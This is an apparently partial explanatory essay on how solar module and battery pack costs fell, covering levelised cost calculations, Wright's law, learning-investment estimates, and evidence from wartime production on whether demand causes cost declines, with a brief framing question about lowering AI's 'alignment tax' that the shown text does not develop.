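# Deployment subsidies, learning curves and the fall in solar and battery costs, with the case for a similar path in AI safety

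## How far solar and battery costs have fallen

The price of a solar photovoltaic module has dropped by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, and the price of a lithium-ion battery pack by more than 90% since 2010. Both technologies started as expensive products for customers with few alternatives, such as satellite builders and makers of portable electronics, and both are now among the cheapest energy equipment on sale. Over the same decades, governments subsidized buyers and manufacturers and funded much of the research. Costs fell roughly as Wright's law predicts, by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, though economists still argue over how much of the fall the public money caused.

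That history raises the question of whether policy could reduce AI's "alignment tax" in the same way, until it disappears. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building and running a safe AI system instead of a less safe one.

### Watts, modules and the rest of the plant

A watt is a rate of energy flow. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts, or 2 kilowatts (kW), while it boils, and one kilowatt for an hour is one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. Manufacturers rate a solar module by the watts it produces under a standard test light of 1,000 watts per square metre, about the strength of full midday sun. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the annual cost survey of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the efficiency of the dominant module type at about 24%, so a module of two square metres is rated at a little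 under 500 watts.

In the mid-1970s, a solar module cost on the order of $100 per watt in today's money. By 2000, the price had fallen below $10. In the first quarter of 2026, European buyers paid between $0.07 per watt for the cheapest grade and $0.25 for two-sided modules, the most widely sold kind, according to Dardour and colleagues.

The module is only part of a solar plant's installed cost, though. The rest, called the balance of system, includes mounting frames, cables, the grid connection, labour, permits and the developer's margin. Accounts differ on whether it also includes the inverter, which converts the module's direct current into the grid's alternating current. IRENA groups the inverter with the module. Across the countries that Dardour and colleagues compared for 2025, modules and inverters averaged only about 35% of the installed cost. The balance of system made up the rest,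 ranging from 49% in Saudi Arabia to 75% in Ireland. Even free modules would therefore reduce the cost of the average plant by at most about a third.

The world average cost of building a large solar plant was $667 per kilowatt in 2025, down 88% from about $5,400 in 2010. IRENA attributes around 60% of the fall between 2010 and 2024 to better modules and inverters and another 30% to the balance of system, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* (2026). Costs in 2025 varied widely by country, from $533 per kilowatt in China to $1,180 in the United States, where import tariffs added to the cost. In Germany, the average rose by 40% to $850 because the balance of system became more expensive, even though module prices fell across Europe.

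Almost all of these figures are prices paid by buyers, which can change without a matching change in production costs. Module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. Dardour and colleagues attribute that mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left firms selling modules for close to, or less than, what they cost to make. Some of the recent fall in prices therefore came at the expense of Chinese manufacturers' shareholders, and it could reverse. Module prices rose by 5% to 14% in early 2026, as producers cut output and ran down their stocks.

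### From dollars per watt to dollars per megawatt-hour

A watt of solar capacity in Brazil yields far more electricity than a watt in Germany, so the price per watt is a poor guide to the price of power. The usual remedy is the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE): the lifetime cost of a plant divided by its lifetime output, with both discounted to present value. Discounting gives less weight to money and electricity that arrive later, and the discount rate stands in for what lenders and shareholders charge for their capital. If output and upkeep are the same every year, the definition reduces to

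LCOE = (capital cost × *k* + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly output, where *k* = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

for a discount rate *r* and a life of *n* years. The factor *k* is the yearly payment that would clear a loan of one dollar over the plant's life.

In IRENA's world averages for 2025, for example, one kilowatt of solar capacity cost $667 to install and about $12.20 a year to maintain. Its capacity factor, the share of its rated output that it achieves over a full year, including nights and cloudy days, was 16.5%. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it therefore produced 8,760 × 0.165 = 1,445 kWh, or 1.445 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the plant lasts 25 years and the discount rate is 5%, *k* is 0.071 and the yearly capital charge is $47.30. Adding maintenance brings the yearly cost to $59.50. Dividing that by 1.445 MWh gives about $41 per MWh, or 4.1 cents per kWh.

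The cost per MWh is very sensitive to the discount rate, because a solar plant burns no fuel and nearly all of its lifetime cost has to be paid before it opens. Dardour and colleagues estimate the real cost of capital at around 3% in countries such as the United States and Australia and above 10% in the riskiest economies. Power from the plant in the example would cost $35 per MWh at 3% and $59 at 10%.

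IRENA's world average cost of solar electricity, weighted across real projects, was $44 per MWh in 2025, down 89% since 2010 and unchanged from 2024. (Some press accounts give $43 for 2024, but IRENA's report gives the same figure for both years, in 2025 dollars.) The average did not fall in 2025 even though installed costs fell by 6%. Dardour and colleagues point to a higher cost of capital and "slightly lower capacity factors". The lower capacity factors probably mattered more than "slightly" suggests, because the average for new plants fell from 17.4% to 16.5%, which is enough by itself to cancel a 6% saving on construction. Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) reported that an estimate by BloombergNEF, a commercial energy research firm, also stopped falling, with the cost for solar plants with fixed panels rising slightly in 2025.

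### Solar against new fossil plants

More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuelled plant in the same market would have. Dardour and colleagues put the share at 96% for onshore wind and 91% for solar.

This is a striking result for a technology that cost more than $400 per MWh in 2010, but it needs qualifying. It covers only plants that were built, and developers rarely build where they expect to lose money. It also compares new plants with new fossil plants, which are easier to undercut than a coal station whose owners paid it off years ago. Fossil power has also become more expensive. A shortage of gas turbines, due in part to demand from data centres, roughly doubled the capital cost of a new gas plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt, and the cost of power from new gas plants in Italy, Germany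 and Japan was rising towards $100 per MWh.

The world average also depends heavily on China, which built most of the capacity. Without China, the solar figure is $55 per MWh instead of $44. National averages ran from $35 in India and $36 in China to $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany. Where gas is cheap, gas power can still cost less than solar. Dardour and colleagues put new American gas power at around $53, below their average for new American solar.

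### The price of a battery pack

The standard measure of battery prices is dollars per kilowatt-hour of capacity, because buyers pay mainly for the amount of energy a battery can hold. A pack is a set of cells assembled with its casing, wiring and control electronics. BloombergNEF has tracked pack prices since 2010, and its survey is the source of nearly every battery price in the press. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) gives the average as $1,474 per kWh in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 93% after inflation. A 60 kWh pack, enough for a mid-sized electric car, would have cost about $88,000 at the 2010 price and costs about $6,500 at the 2025 price.

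The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack was still falling steeply until recently, from $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey then found that the average had risen 5% to $117. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, noted that the only earlier annual increase in the series came in 2022. The survey uses constant dollars and restates past prices in each edition, so the 5% rise is measured from a restated 2025 average of $111 rather than the $108 published at the time. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the restated figure and puts the fall since 2010 at 92%.

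The main causes were US tariffs, China's cuts to tax rebates on battery exports, its new consumption tax on cells, and higher than expected orders for grid batteries. None of these suggests that manufacturers have become less able to make batteries cheaply. BloombergNEF thinks the average price may fall again in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. A single year's price change is weak evidence about the underlying cost of production. This also applies to the 8% drop in 2025, when Chinese factories had far more capacity than they could use.

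Battery pack prices, like solar module prices, cover only part of the cost of a finished power station. For a complete grid battery that can deliver its full power for four hours, Dardour and colleagues estimate an installed cost of $140 per kWh in 2025, close to 30% less than in 2024 and about 95% less than in 2010.

### Night, winter and the grid

LCOE counts every megawatt-hour equally, regardless of when it is produced. But a buyer may pay nothing for a megawatt-hour at noon in summer and a great deal for one on a winter evening. This price gap widens as solar spreads, because all the panels in a region produce at the same time. Wholesale electricity prices in Europe and Australia are zero or negative for a growing number of hours, and grid operators sometimes order solar plants to switch off. LCOE also leaves out the cost of power lines from sunny places to cities and of backup power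 for cloudy weeks.

A May 2026 IRENA study estimated the "firm" LCOE of solar with storage, which is the cost of steady, round-the-clock supply from a single project, including the batteries and surplus panels needed to reach a set level of reliability. At good sites, with 95% reliability, it was between $54 and $82 per MWh in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020.

Developers of the Al Dhafra project in the United Arab Emirates plan to supply a constant 1 gigawatt, about the output of a medium-sized thermal power station, using 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Around midday, the panels will produce several times the required gigawatt. The surplus will charge the batteries, which can then supply the full gigawatt for 19 hours. IRENA expects the power to cost around $70 per MWh.

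Making solar power firm roughly doubles its price. PV Tech reports that in Brazil, India, South Africa, Australia and the Gulf, IRENA estimated the 2025 price of solar alone at $29 to $39 per MWh and of firm solar at $65 to $82. Higher reliability also raises the price. Among 252 Chinese projects in the study, the lowest price for firm power was $30 per MWh at 90% reliability and about $46 at 99%.

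At those costs, solar with batteries already competes with new gas in sunny countries, but the figures do much less to solve the problem of winter. A battery that pays for itself by charging and discharging every day would be prohibitively expensive if it had to store solar power from July until January, so a northern country would also need wind, imports or some other source. New German solar plants had a capacity factor of 13% in 2025, against 21.5% in Brazil, and those figures don't account for the season in which the power was produced. The firm LCOE also describes a single project and excludes the wider grid. The 2025 estimates depend on that year's very low battery prices, and packs for stationary storage cost 23% more in 2026.

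### The buyers and the makers

The lead in solar has passed through four countries. Bell Laboratories in the United States built the first practical silicon cell in 1954. Satellites provided a market where price hardly mattered, and after the 1973 oil crisis the federal government funded research and bought early modules for use on the ground. Japan began its own research programme in 1974, and its electronics firms put small cells into pocket calculators. From 1994 the Japanese state paid part of the cost of household roof systems, and by 2000 Japan led the world in both making and installing panels. Germany then became the largest buyer for most of a decade, after a law passed in 2000 guaranteed a price for solar electricity. Chinese firms grew by supplying this European demand and were the largest makers by the end of the 2000s. China became the largest buyer as well in 2013. It installed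 315 of the 511 gigawatts added worldwide in 2025 and holds more than 90% of manufacturing capacity. Lithium-ion batteries have a shorter history. Sony sold the first cells in Japan in 1991, for portable electronics, and in the 2010s cars became the main market and China the main producer.

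## The experience curve and what it predicts

While the lead in solar moved from country to country, module prices kept falling roughly in line with Wright's law, also called the experience curve. Aircraft manufacturers had noticed the pattern by the 1930s, and researchers have since found it in products as different as transistors and beer. Energy modellers use it to estimate how far a technology's cost will fall and how much spending that will take.

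### Wright's aircraft

In 1936, Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how an aeroplane's cost changes with the number built. The cost fell quickly over the first few aircraft and more slowly after that. His figures formed a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Hirschmann (1964) illustrated the rule in *Profit from the Learning Curve*: the eighth plane took 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

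*The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) reports that the idea had already figured in military procurement for at least a decade when Wright wrote about it, and that he took care not to call his result a learning curve. A 1967 thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, points out that his hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the planes built so far. Later users often apply the rule to the cost of the latest unit instead, but the two versions give practically the same rate of decline once production is large.

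In its modern form, Wright's law is

*c* = *c*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*a*)

where *c*₀ is the cost of a unit when cumulative production stands at *Q*₀, and *c* is the cost when it has grown to *Q*. The exponent *a* sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*a*), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*a*). An exponent of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%, which older texts call an "80% curve", and an exponent of 0.152 gives 10%. Most published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%, according to a review cited by Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*. For minerals and fossil fuels the exponent is close to zero.

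Each doubling of cumulative production takes as much new production as everything that came before it. A young technology can double its total in a year or two, while a mature one may need decades. This is why the cost of an old product can look flat even if the experience curve still holds.

### Scale, learning and time

The experience curve depends on cumulative production, while economies of scale depend on output per year, and people often confuse the two. If a factory makes 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of modules every year for ten years, its scale stays the same, so economies of scale alone predict no fall in cost after the first year. But its cumulative production grows tenfold over that time, and at a 20% learning rate Wright's law predicts a fall of about 52%.

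Learning by doing is one explanation for such a fall, as workers get faster and engineers find ways to waste less material. But the curve only relates cost to cumulative production, which doesn't establish that extra production lowers costs. Other causes, such as research, larger factories or cheaper inputs, can produce the same line.

Moore's law leaves out production. It began as the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled every year, and later every two years, as *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts. Researchers now use the name for the general claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The difference matters for subsidies because a government can simply wait for solar panels to get cheap if Moore's law describes the real process. If Wright's law does, production causes the fall in cost, so buying panels speeds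 it up and waiting delays it.

Unfortunately, the two laws are very hard to tell apart. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, a researcher on technological change, showed why. Suppose cost falls exponentially with time, as Moore's law predicts, so that *c* = *c*₀e^(−*mt*), and cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *Q* = *Q*₀e^(*gt*). The second equation gives *t* = ln(*Q*/*Q*₀)/*g*. Putting that into the first gives

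*c* = *c*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law with *a* = *m*/*g*. Any technology whose cost falls steadily while its output grows steadily will therefore trace out a perfect experience curve, even if production had no effect on cost at all.

Solar fits Sahal's formula almost exactly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used 41 years of module prices and estimated *m* at 0.121 and *g* at 0.318, which mean that prices fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37%. Dividing *m* by *g* gives 0.38. The paper's direct estimate of the exponent from prices and production was also 0.38, which is equivalent to a learning rate of 23%.

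Researchers can distinguish the two laws only by studying a technology whose output speeds up, slows down or stops, and such cases are rare. Even when yearly production fluctuates, the cumulative total smooths out most of the variation.

### What it costs to reach parity

Suppose manufacturers have built 10 GW of a new technology so far, and it costs $1.00 per watt while its established rival costs $0.50. Until the costs meet, someone has to pay the difference on every watt. The total of those extra payments is the learning investment.

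The cost has to halve, so parity comes when cumulative production reaches *Q*₀ × 2^(1/*a*). At a 20% learning rate, that takes 3.1 doublings and brings cumulative production to about 86 GW. Adding up the cost of each watt (the integral of the Wright's law formula from 10 to 86 GW) gives $48.8 billion. Buying the same 76 GW of the rival would have cost $38.1 billion, so the learning investment is $10.7 billion. At a 10% learning rate, halving the cost takes 6.6 doublings, so parity comes at about 956 GW and the learning investment is $79 billion.

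| Learning rate | Exponent *a* | Doublings to parity | Cumulative production at parity | Learning investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 6.6 | 956 GW | $79 billion |
| 15% | 0.234 | 4.3 | 192 GW | $21 billion |
| 20% | 0.322 | 3.1 | 86 GW | $11 billion |
| 23% | 0.377 | 2.7 | 63 GW | $8 billion |

Halving the learning rate from 20% to 10% makes the bill more than seven times as large. A government that plans for $11 billion but is wrong about the exponent could spend the whole budget and still be far from parity. The exponent is also hard to estimate, even for solar, which has one of the longest records of any energy technology. Lafond and colleagues found a solar learning rate of 23%, while a review they cite of earlier studies found an average of 20.2%.

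If the rival's price drops to $0.40 while the new technology is catching up, parity at a 20% learning rate takes one more doubling, to 172 GW, and the learning investment rises to $22 billion.

After parity, buyers start to save money. In the first example, with a 20% learning rate and a rival at $0.50, the savings repay the $11 billion by the time cumulative production reaches about 220 GW. At 10%, they don't repay the $79 billion until about 2,700 GW. Both figures ignore interest, which would raise them. So the investment makes sense only if the eventual market is big enough. Way and colleagues modeled a choice between two technologies and found, in some cases, a critical level of demand below which it was best to spend little on the technology with the higher learning rate and above which it was best to invest heavily in it.

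### How well the curve forecasts

The standard test of a forecasting formula is hindcasting. A researcher fits the formula to data up to a chosen past year, forecasts the years that followed and compares the forecast with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies and six formulas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula using only annual output, which represents pure economies of scale, was worse over short periods but not dramatically so, which means scale probably accounts for much of what the experience curve predicts. A formula combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign that it was fitting noise. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

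They also published a forecast, based on data up to 2009 and Moore's law, that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kWh in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. By their rule of thumb, power from large plants costs about two-thirds as much, or 4 cents. IRENA's world average for large plants was 4.4 cents in 2025. The comparison is rough because the two figures use dollars of different years, but the forecast was clearly about right.

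Lafond and colleagues went further and asked how large the errors should be. They applied Wright's law to year-to-year changes in cost for 51 technologies, and again it beat Moore's law only slightly. Leaving aside a correction for correlated shocks, the variance of their forecast error is approximately

σ² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes behind it. The *τ* term represents future shocks piling up. The *τ*²/*m* term represents error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further ahead the trend is extended. The errors they observed were about as large as the theory predicted. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had obtained a similar result for Moore's law.

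With solar's figures and the correction included, the formula's central forecast is a 70% fall in module prices over ten years of normal growth, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 4% to about 91%.

These tests probably make the curve look more useful than it would be to someone planning a subsidy. The hindcasts for Wright's law used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The data came mostly from published experience curves, and researchers seldom publish a curve for a product whose cost never fell. Way, Ives and colleagues acknowledge in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Hindcasting on a sample of successes doesn't solve the problem of picking out the ones that will improve. The tests also aren't independent, since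 J. Doyne Farmer of Oxford co-wrote all of them.

### The energy models that were too pessimistic

Even a rough forecast can be valuable if the alternatives are worse, and for solar they were much worse. Many of the scenarios in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every one was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, to about 20% of their 2010 level by 2020, while the average projection implied 77%.

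Many of these models already included Wright's law, but modellers had added limits on how fast solar could grow and "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. They did this because a model that accounts for future cost declines may otherwise project solar being built faster than any real economy could build it. But the numbers they chose were largely guesswork, and actual costs have since fallen below several of the floors.

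Way and colleagues' hindcasts did far better, with most later costs for solar, wind and batteries falling inside the 95% interval. But like the earlier tests, those hindcasts used actual production figures, which the energy models had to project, so the comparison was not quite fair. A simple Wright's law forecast published in 2010 is better evidence because it was made before the outcomes were known. Way and colleagues report that it predicted solar costs in 2020 far more accurately than any of the energy models' projections did.

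### Two forecasts for 2050

Wright's and Moore's laws should eventually predict different costs for solar, because its output can't keep growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Growth has to slow before then. Costs would then fall more slowly under Wright's law, because each doubling of cumulative production would take longer, but at the same pace as before under Moore's law.

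Their median forecast for the average cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per MWh under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law, in 2020 dollars. Both are far below the 2025 average of $44, and they consider the difference between the two forecasts small compared with the uncertainty in either. They forecast module and balance-of-system costs separately because both have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. They expect a much slower decline for onshore wind, whose installation costs have not fallen.

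The solar forecasts assume that capacity factors and the cost of capital stay constant on average. In 2025, capacity factors fell and the cost of capital rose, but one year is weak evidence about 2050.

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that most of the more recent energy-model scenarios agree well with their solar forecast once outdated starting costs are corrected. They compared about 570 of these scenarios with their forecasts, and 85% still put the cost of building solar plants above the median forecast. Most of that gap came from the starting costs.

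### The polysilicon shortage

Between about 2004 and 2008, solar output grew quickly but module prices stopped falling. At the average rates Lafond and colleagues estimated for the full 41 years, prices should have fallen by about 38% over those four years. Solar cells are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chipmakers also use. Subsidized demand for panels outgrew the supply, and new refineries took years to build, so the price of polysilicon soared.

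Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, noted the rise in material costs and reported that industry experts expected it to be a "short-lived aberration". The experts were right. New refineries opened, polysilicon became cheap again and module prices fell steeply.

A four-year stall doesn't refute the experience curve. By Lafond and colleagues' error formula, a stall at least that bad had roughly a one in eleven chance. Their estimate of the usual noise includes the shortage years, which makes the stall look a little less unusual than it was. But the chance of such a stall also makes the curve a poor guide to prices over a typical government's term.

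The shortage also shows why price is an unreliable measure of cost. A module's price covers the materials, the work of turning them into a module, and the manufacturer's margin. During the shortage, materials became more expensive while manufacturers continued to improve the rest of the process, for example by cutting thinner wafers. The higher polysilicon price was a real cost to module makers, but much of the increase was profit for the refiners, because purifying silicon had not become much harder. Part of what buyers and the governments subsidizing them paid was therefore due to scarcity.

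Prices can also fall faster than costs, as they did during the recent glut of Chinese modules. A learning rate for solar measured from prices would have been almost zero between 2004 and 2008, and far too high over the next few years. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred cost data, but often only prices were available, including for solar modules. Over 41 years the swings in margins largely cancel out, but 39 of the 51 technologies in their dataset have fewer than 20 years of data.

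## Whether more production causes lower costs

The forecasting tests of Wright's law checked whether the correlation between cost and cumulative production would continue. A government planning a subsidy needs to know how much cheaper solar panels will become if it pays for extra panels that people would not otherwise have bought. A formula can pass every forecasting test and still give the wrong answer, because the tests don't compare costs with and without the extra panels.

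### Why a fitted curve is weak evidence

If chipmakers find a cheaper way to refine silicon, solar panels become cheaper, people buy more of them, and cumulative production rises. On a graph of cost against cumulative production, this looks just like learning by doing, but the fall in cost caused the rise in production, which economists call reverse causality.

Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to the number of panels produced, such as university research or better machinery from another industry. In a regression that includes only cumulative production, this progress will show up as learning (omitted variable bias).

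Adding a time trend to the regression can't reliably separate the effect of steady outside progress from that of cumulative production when output grows steadily. Cumulative production and time then rise together, as in Sahal's derivation, a problem known as collinearity.

Collinearity has been a problem in studies of energy. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a 2006 study by Papineau in which adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience on the cost of renewables. Söderholm and Sundqvist found the same in 2007 in some versions of their model. When they also included research spending, the time trend mostly absorbed the effect of research, and the estimate for experience stayed fairly stable.

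### Nordhaus's bias

In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2011) worked out how far progress that doesn't come from production can distort a learning rate. He assumed that every quantity grows or shrinks exponentially, which keeps the algebra short.

Let *r* be the true exponent, meaning the effect that production really has on cost, and let *h* be the yearly rate of outside progress. If output grows at a rate *g*, cumulative production grows at *g* as well, so cost falls each year at the rate

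*p* = *h* + *rg*

Sales grow partly because the product gets cheaper and partly for other reasons, such as rising incomes. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and let *z* be the growth in demand from everything else. If price follows cost, then

*g* = *ep* + *z*

Putting the first equation into the second gives *g* = *e*(*h* + *rg*) + *z*, and solving for *g* gives

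*g* = (*eh* + *z*) ÷ (1 − *er*)

A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production on logarithmic axes will measure a slope of *p*/*g*. The fitted exponent *a* is therefore

*a* = *r* + *h*/*g*

The fitted exponent equals the true one only if there is no outside progress. Otherwise it is too high, as long as *er* is below 1.

For example, if the true exponent is 0.1, outside progress cuts costs by 2% a year, the price elasticity of demand is 1 and demand grows by 4% a year for other reasons, then output grows at 0.06 ÷ 0.9, or 6.7% a year. The fitted exponent is 0.1 + 0.02/0.067 = 0.4. The data will fit an experience curve perfectly, with a learning rate of about 24%, although the true rate is about 7%. A government that paid for one extra doubling of production, expecting costs to fall by a quarter, would get a fall of about 7%.

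An experience curve can fit the data even if production has no effect on costs. If *r* and *z* are both zero, all growth in sales comes from falling prices, and the fitted exponent is 1/*e*. With an elasticity of 3, the apparent learning rate is 21%, which is typical of published experience curves, but it measures only how buyers respond to price.

Outside progress biases the estimate even when buyers don't respond to price. If the elasticity in the first example is zero instead of 1, output grows more slowly, the fitted exponent rises to 0.6 and the apparent learning rate is 34%.

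Nordhaus also fitted learning curves to American data. For private business outside farming between 1948 and 2007, cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with every doubling of cumulative output. He then looked at 34 separate industries. Without a time trend, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The estimates with and without a time trend had almost no correlation (0.009).

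These are unusually hard cases for the method, because the output of a whole industry tends to grow smoothly. They are good evidence that ordinary regressions can't measure learning, but little evidence about whether learning happens. Many energy models nevertheless use learning rates from such regressions to choose the cheapest long-run mix of technologies. These models count cheaper panels in the future as a benefit of building solar panels today. If the learning rate is too high, the estimated benefit will be too large, and the chosen mix will include too much of the technology.

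### American war production

To separate the effects of production experience from those of time, researchers need a product whose output didn't grow smoothly and whose buyers weren't responding to its price. American military production in the Second World War comes close to meeting both conditions.

Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 and went on rising, but war production levelled off in 1943 and 1944 and fell in 1945. Battlefield needs mostly determined what the military ordered. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price had been one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the March 1942 list left it out and had only three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

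Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 vehicles a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling. If economies of scale had been the main cause of the fall, labour per vehicle should have risen again when output dropped. Labour hours per vehicle also stayed close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes. If they had fallen by a fixed percentage each month, the line should have become steeper once production slowed.

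Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets to test this more widely. One has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and Ford products. Another has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, taken partly from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for contracts in the branches of the War Department. They estimated the effects of experience and a steady time trend together. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

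| Wartime data | Learning rate, no time trend | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 indices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In all three datasets, the learning rate falls when the regression includes a time trend, as Nordhaus predicted, but it doesn't fall to zero. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered in "roughly similar proportions".

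The average hides a lot of variation between products. The labour data come mostly from aircraft, where the hours per unit fell by 6.6% a month, compared with 0.8% a month for unit costs and contract prices. The contract prices of the Quartermaster, the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, went up during the war. American manufacturers had made clothes for a very long time before 1940, so even a huge order did little to increase their total experience. (The 7% in the table leaves the Quartermaster out.)

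The equal split is also uncertain. For contract prices, neither experience nor time is statistically significant when the regression includes both. The *Online Appendix* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) reports that if each branch has its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappears. In the labour data, using the previous month's experience instead of the current month's halves the exponent, from 0.22 to 0.11. The unit cost and contract price results also depend on rough guesses about how much of each product Americans had made before the war. If the true amounts were a twentieth of those guesses, time would explain all of the fall in contract prices, although an error that large is unlikely.

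The labour results are more reliable than the contract results. The evidence supports the claim that experience caused a substantial part of the fall in costs, at least for products that were fairly new, but it is not precise enough to put that share at exactly 50%.

### Machinery, scale and pressure

Even if more orders did lower costs, workers and managers may not have learned much. These regressions measure experience by cumulative production, so its estimated effect can include the effect of anything else that grew at the same time. Peter Thompson collected better records of the equipment in the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessels. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary of his 2001 study, earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning, and labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital.

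This objection is strongest against the labour data. If a yard buys a crane and each ship then takes fewer hours to build, labour productivity rises, but someone still has to pay for the crane. The total cost of a ship therefore falls by a smaller percentage than the hours, and might not fall at all. This may partly explain why labour hours fell so much faster than unit costs.

In a 1999 study of Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17 bomber, Kazuhiro Mishina raised a different objection. After accounting for capital, he found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing cut production, even though cumulative production was still rising. He concluded that cumulative production wasn't the cause of the productivity growth. The M-20 is a counterexample. Lafond and colleagues also report that Mishina's result doesn't generalize to their data, where current output had very little effect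 once they accounted for experience and time.

How long a subsidy's benefit lasts depends on why costs fell. Most of the benefit should survive after the subsidy ends if costs fell because of accumulated experience, but costs may rise again as soon as the orders stop if they fell because factories were running at a larger scale.

Reverse causality can also arise from the choice of factories. The military may have ordered bombers for strategic reasons, but it had good reason to give the work to plants that could deliver. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that aircraft plants with more cumulative production had already been more productive over the previous twelve months. Some of the apparent learning in older studies was therefore due to good plants getting more work. This is a problem for Lafond and colleagues too, since 124 of their 152 labour series come from individual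 aircraft plants. They acknowledge that efficient firms could expect repeat orders, but argue that the military needed nearly every available factory and so had little choice.

Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. He predicted demand for each production line from the output of all *other* lines making the same type. When the generals wanted more bombers, orders rose for nearly every bomber plant, including the unproductive ones. Demand predicted this way leaves out the extra orders that a plant won because it was unusually productive.

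With this method, a 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Ilzetzki found a similar gain in total factor productivity, which compares output with both labour and capital. This partly answers Thompson's objection, but Ilzetzki measured capital mainly by factory floor space, so a better-equipped plant of the same size would still look more productive.

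In the year after an increase in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% more at plants that were already using their labour and equipment heavily than at other plants. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can fill a new order by switching them on, while a plant at full capacity has to find a better method. During the war, manufacturers replaced nearly handmade production with standardized parts and production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. The published article, Ilzetzki (2024), reports that plants made these changes mainly when capacity was tight.

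Ilzetzki's study is the best evidence that demand itself raised productivity, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Mishina and Lafond, because in his data a jump in current output is almost the same as a jump in cumulative output. His estimates also become too noisy after about a year to show how long the gains lasted.

### From aircraft to solar panels

Some differences between wartime factories and the solar industry suggest that demand would lower costs more in solar. Wartime contracts gave manufacturers little reason to cut costs, since the government reimbursed their expenses or renegotiated the price afterwards. A solar manufacturer that cuts its costs can keep the savings, at least until competitors catch up.

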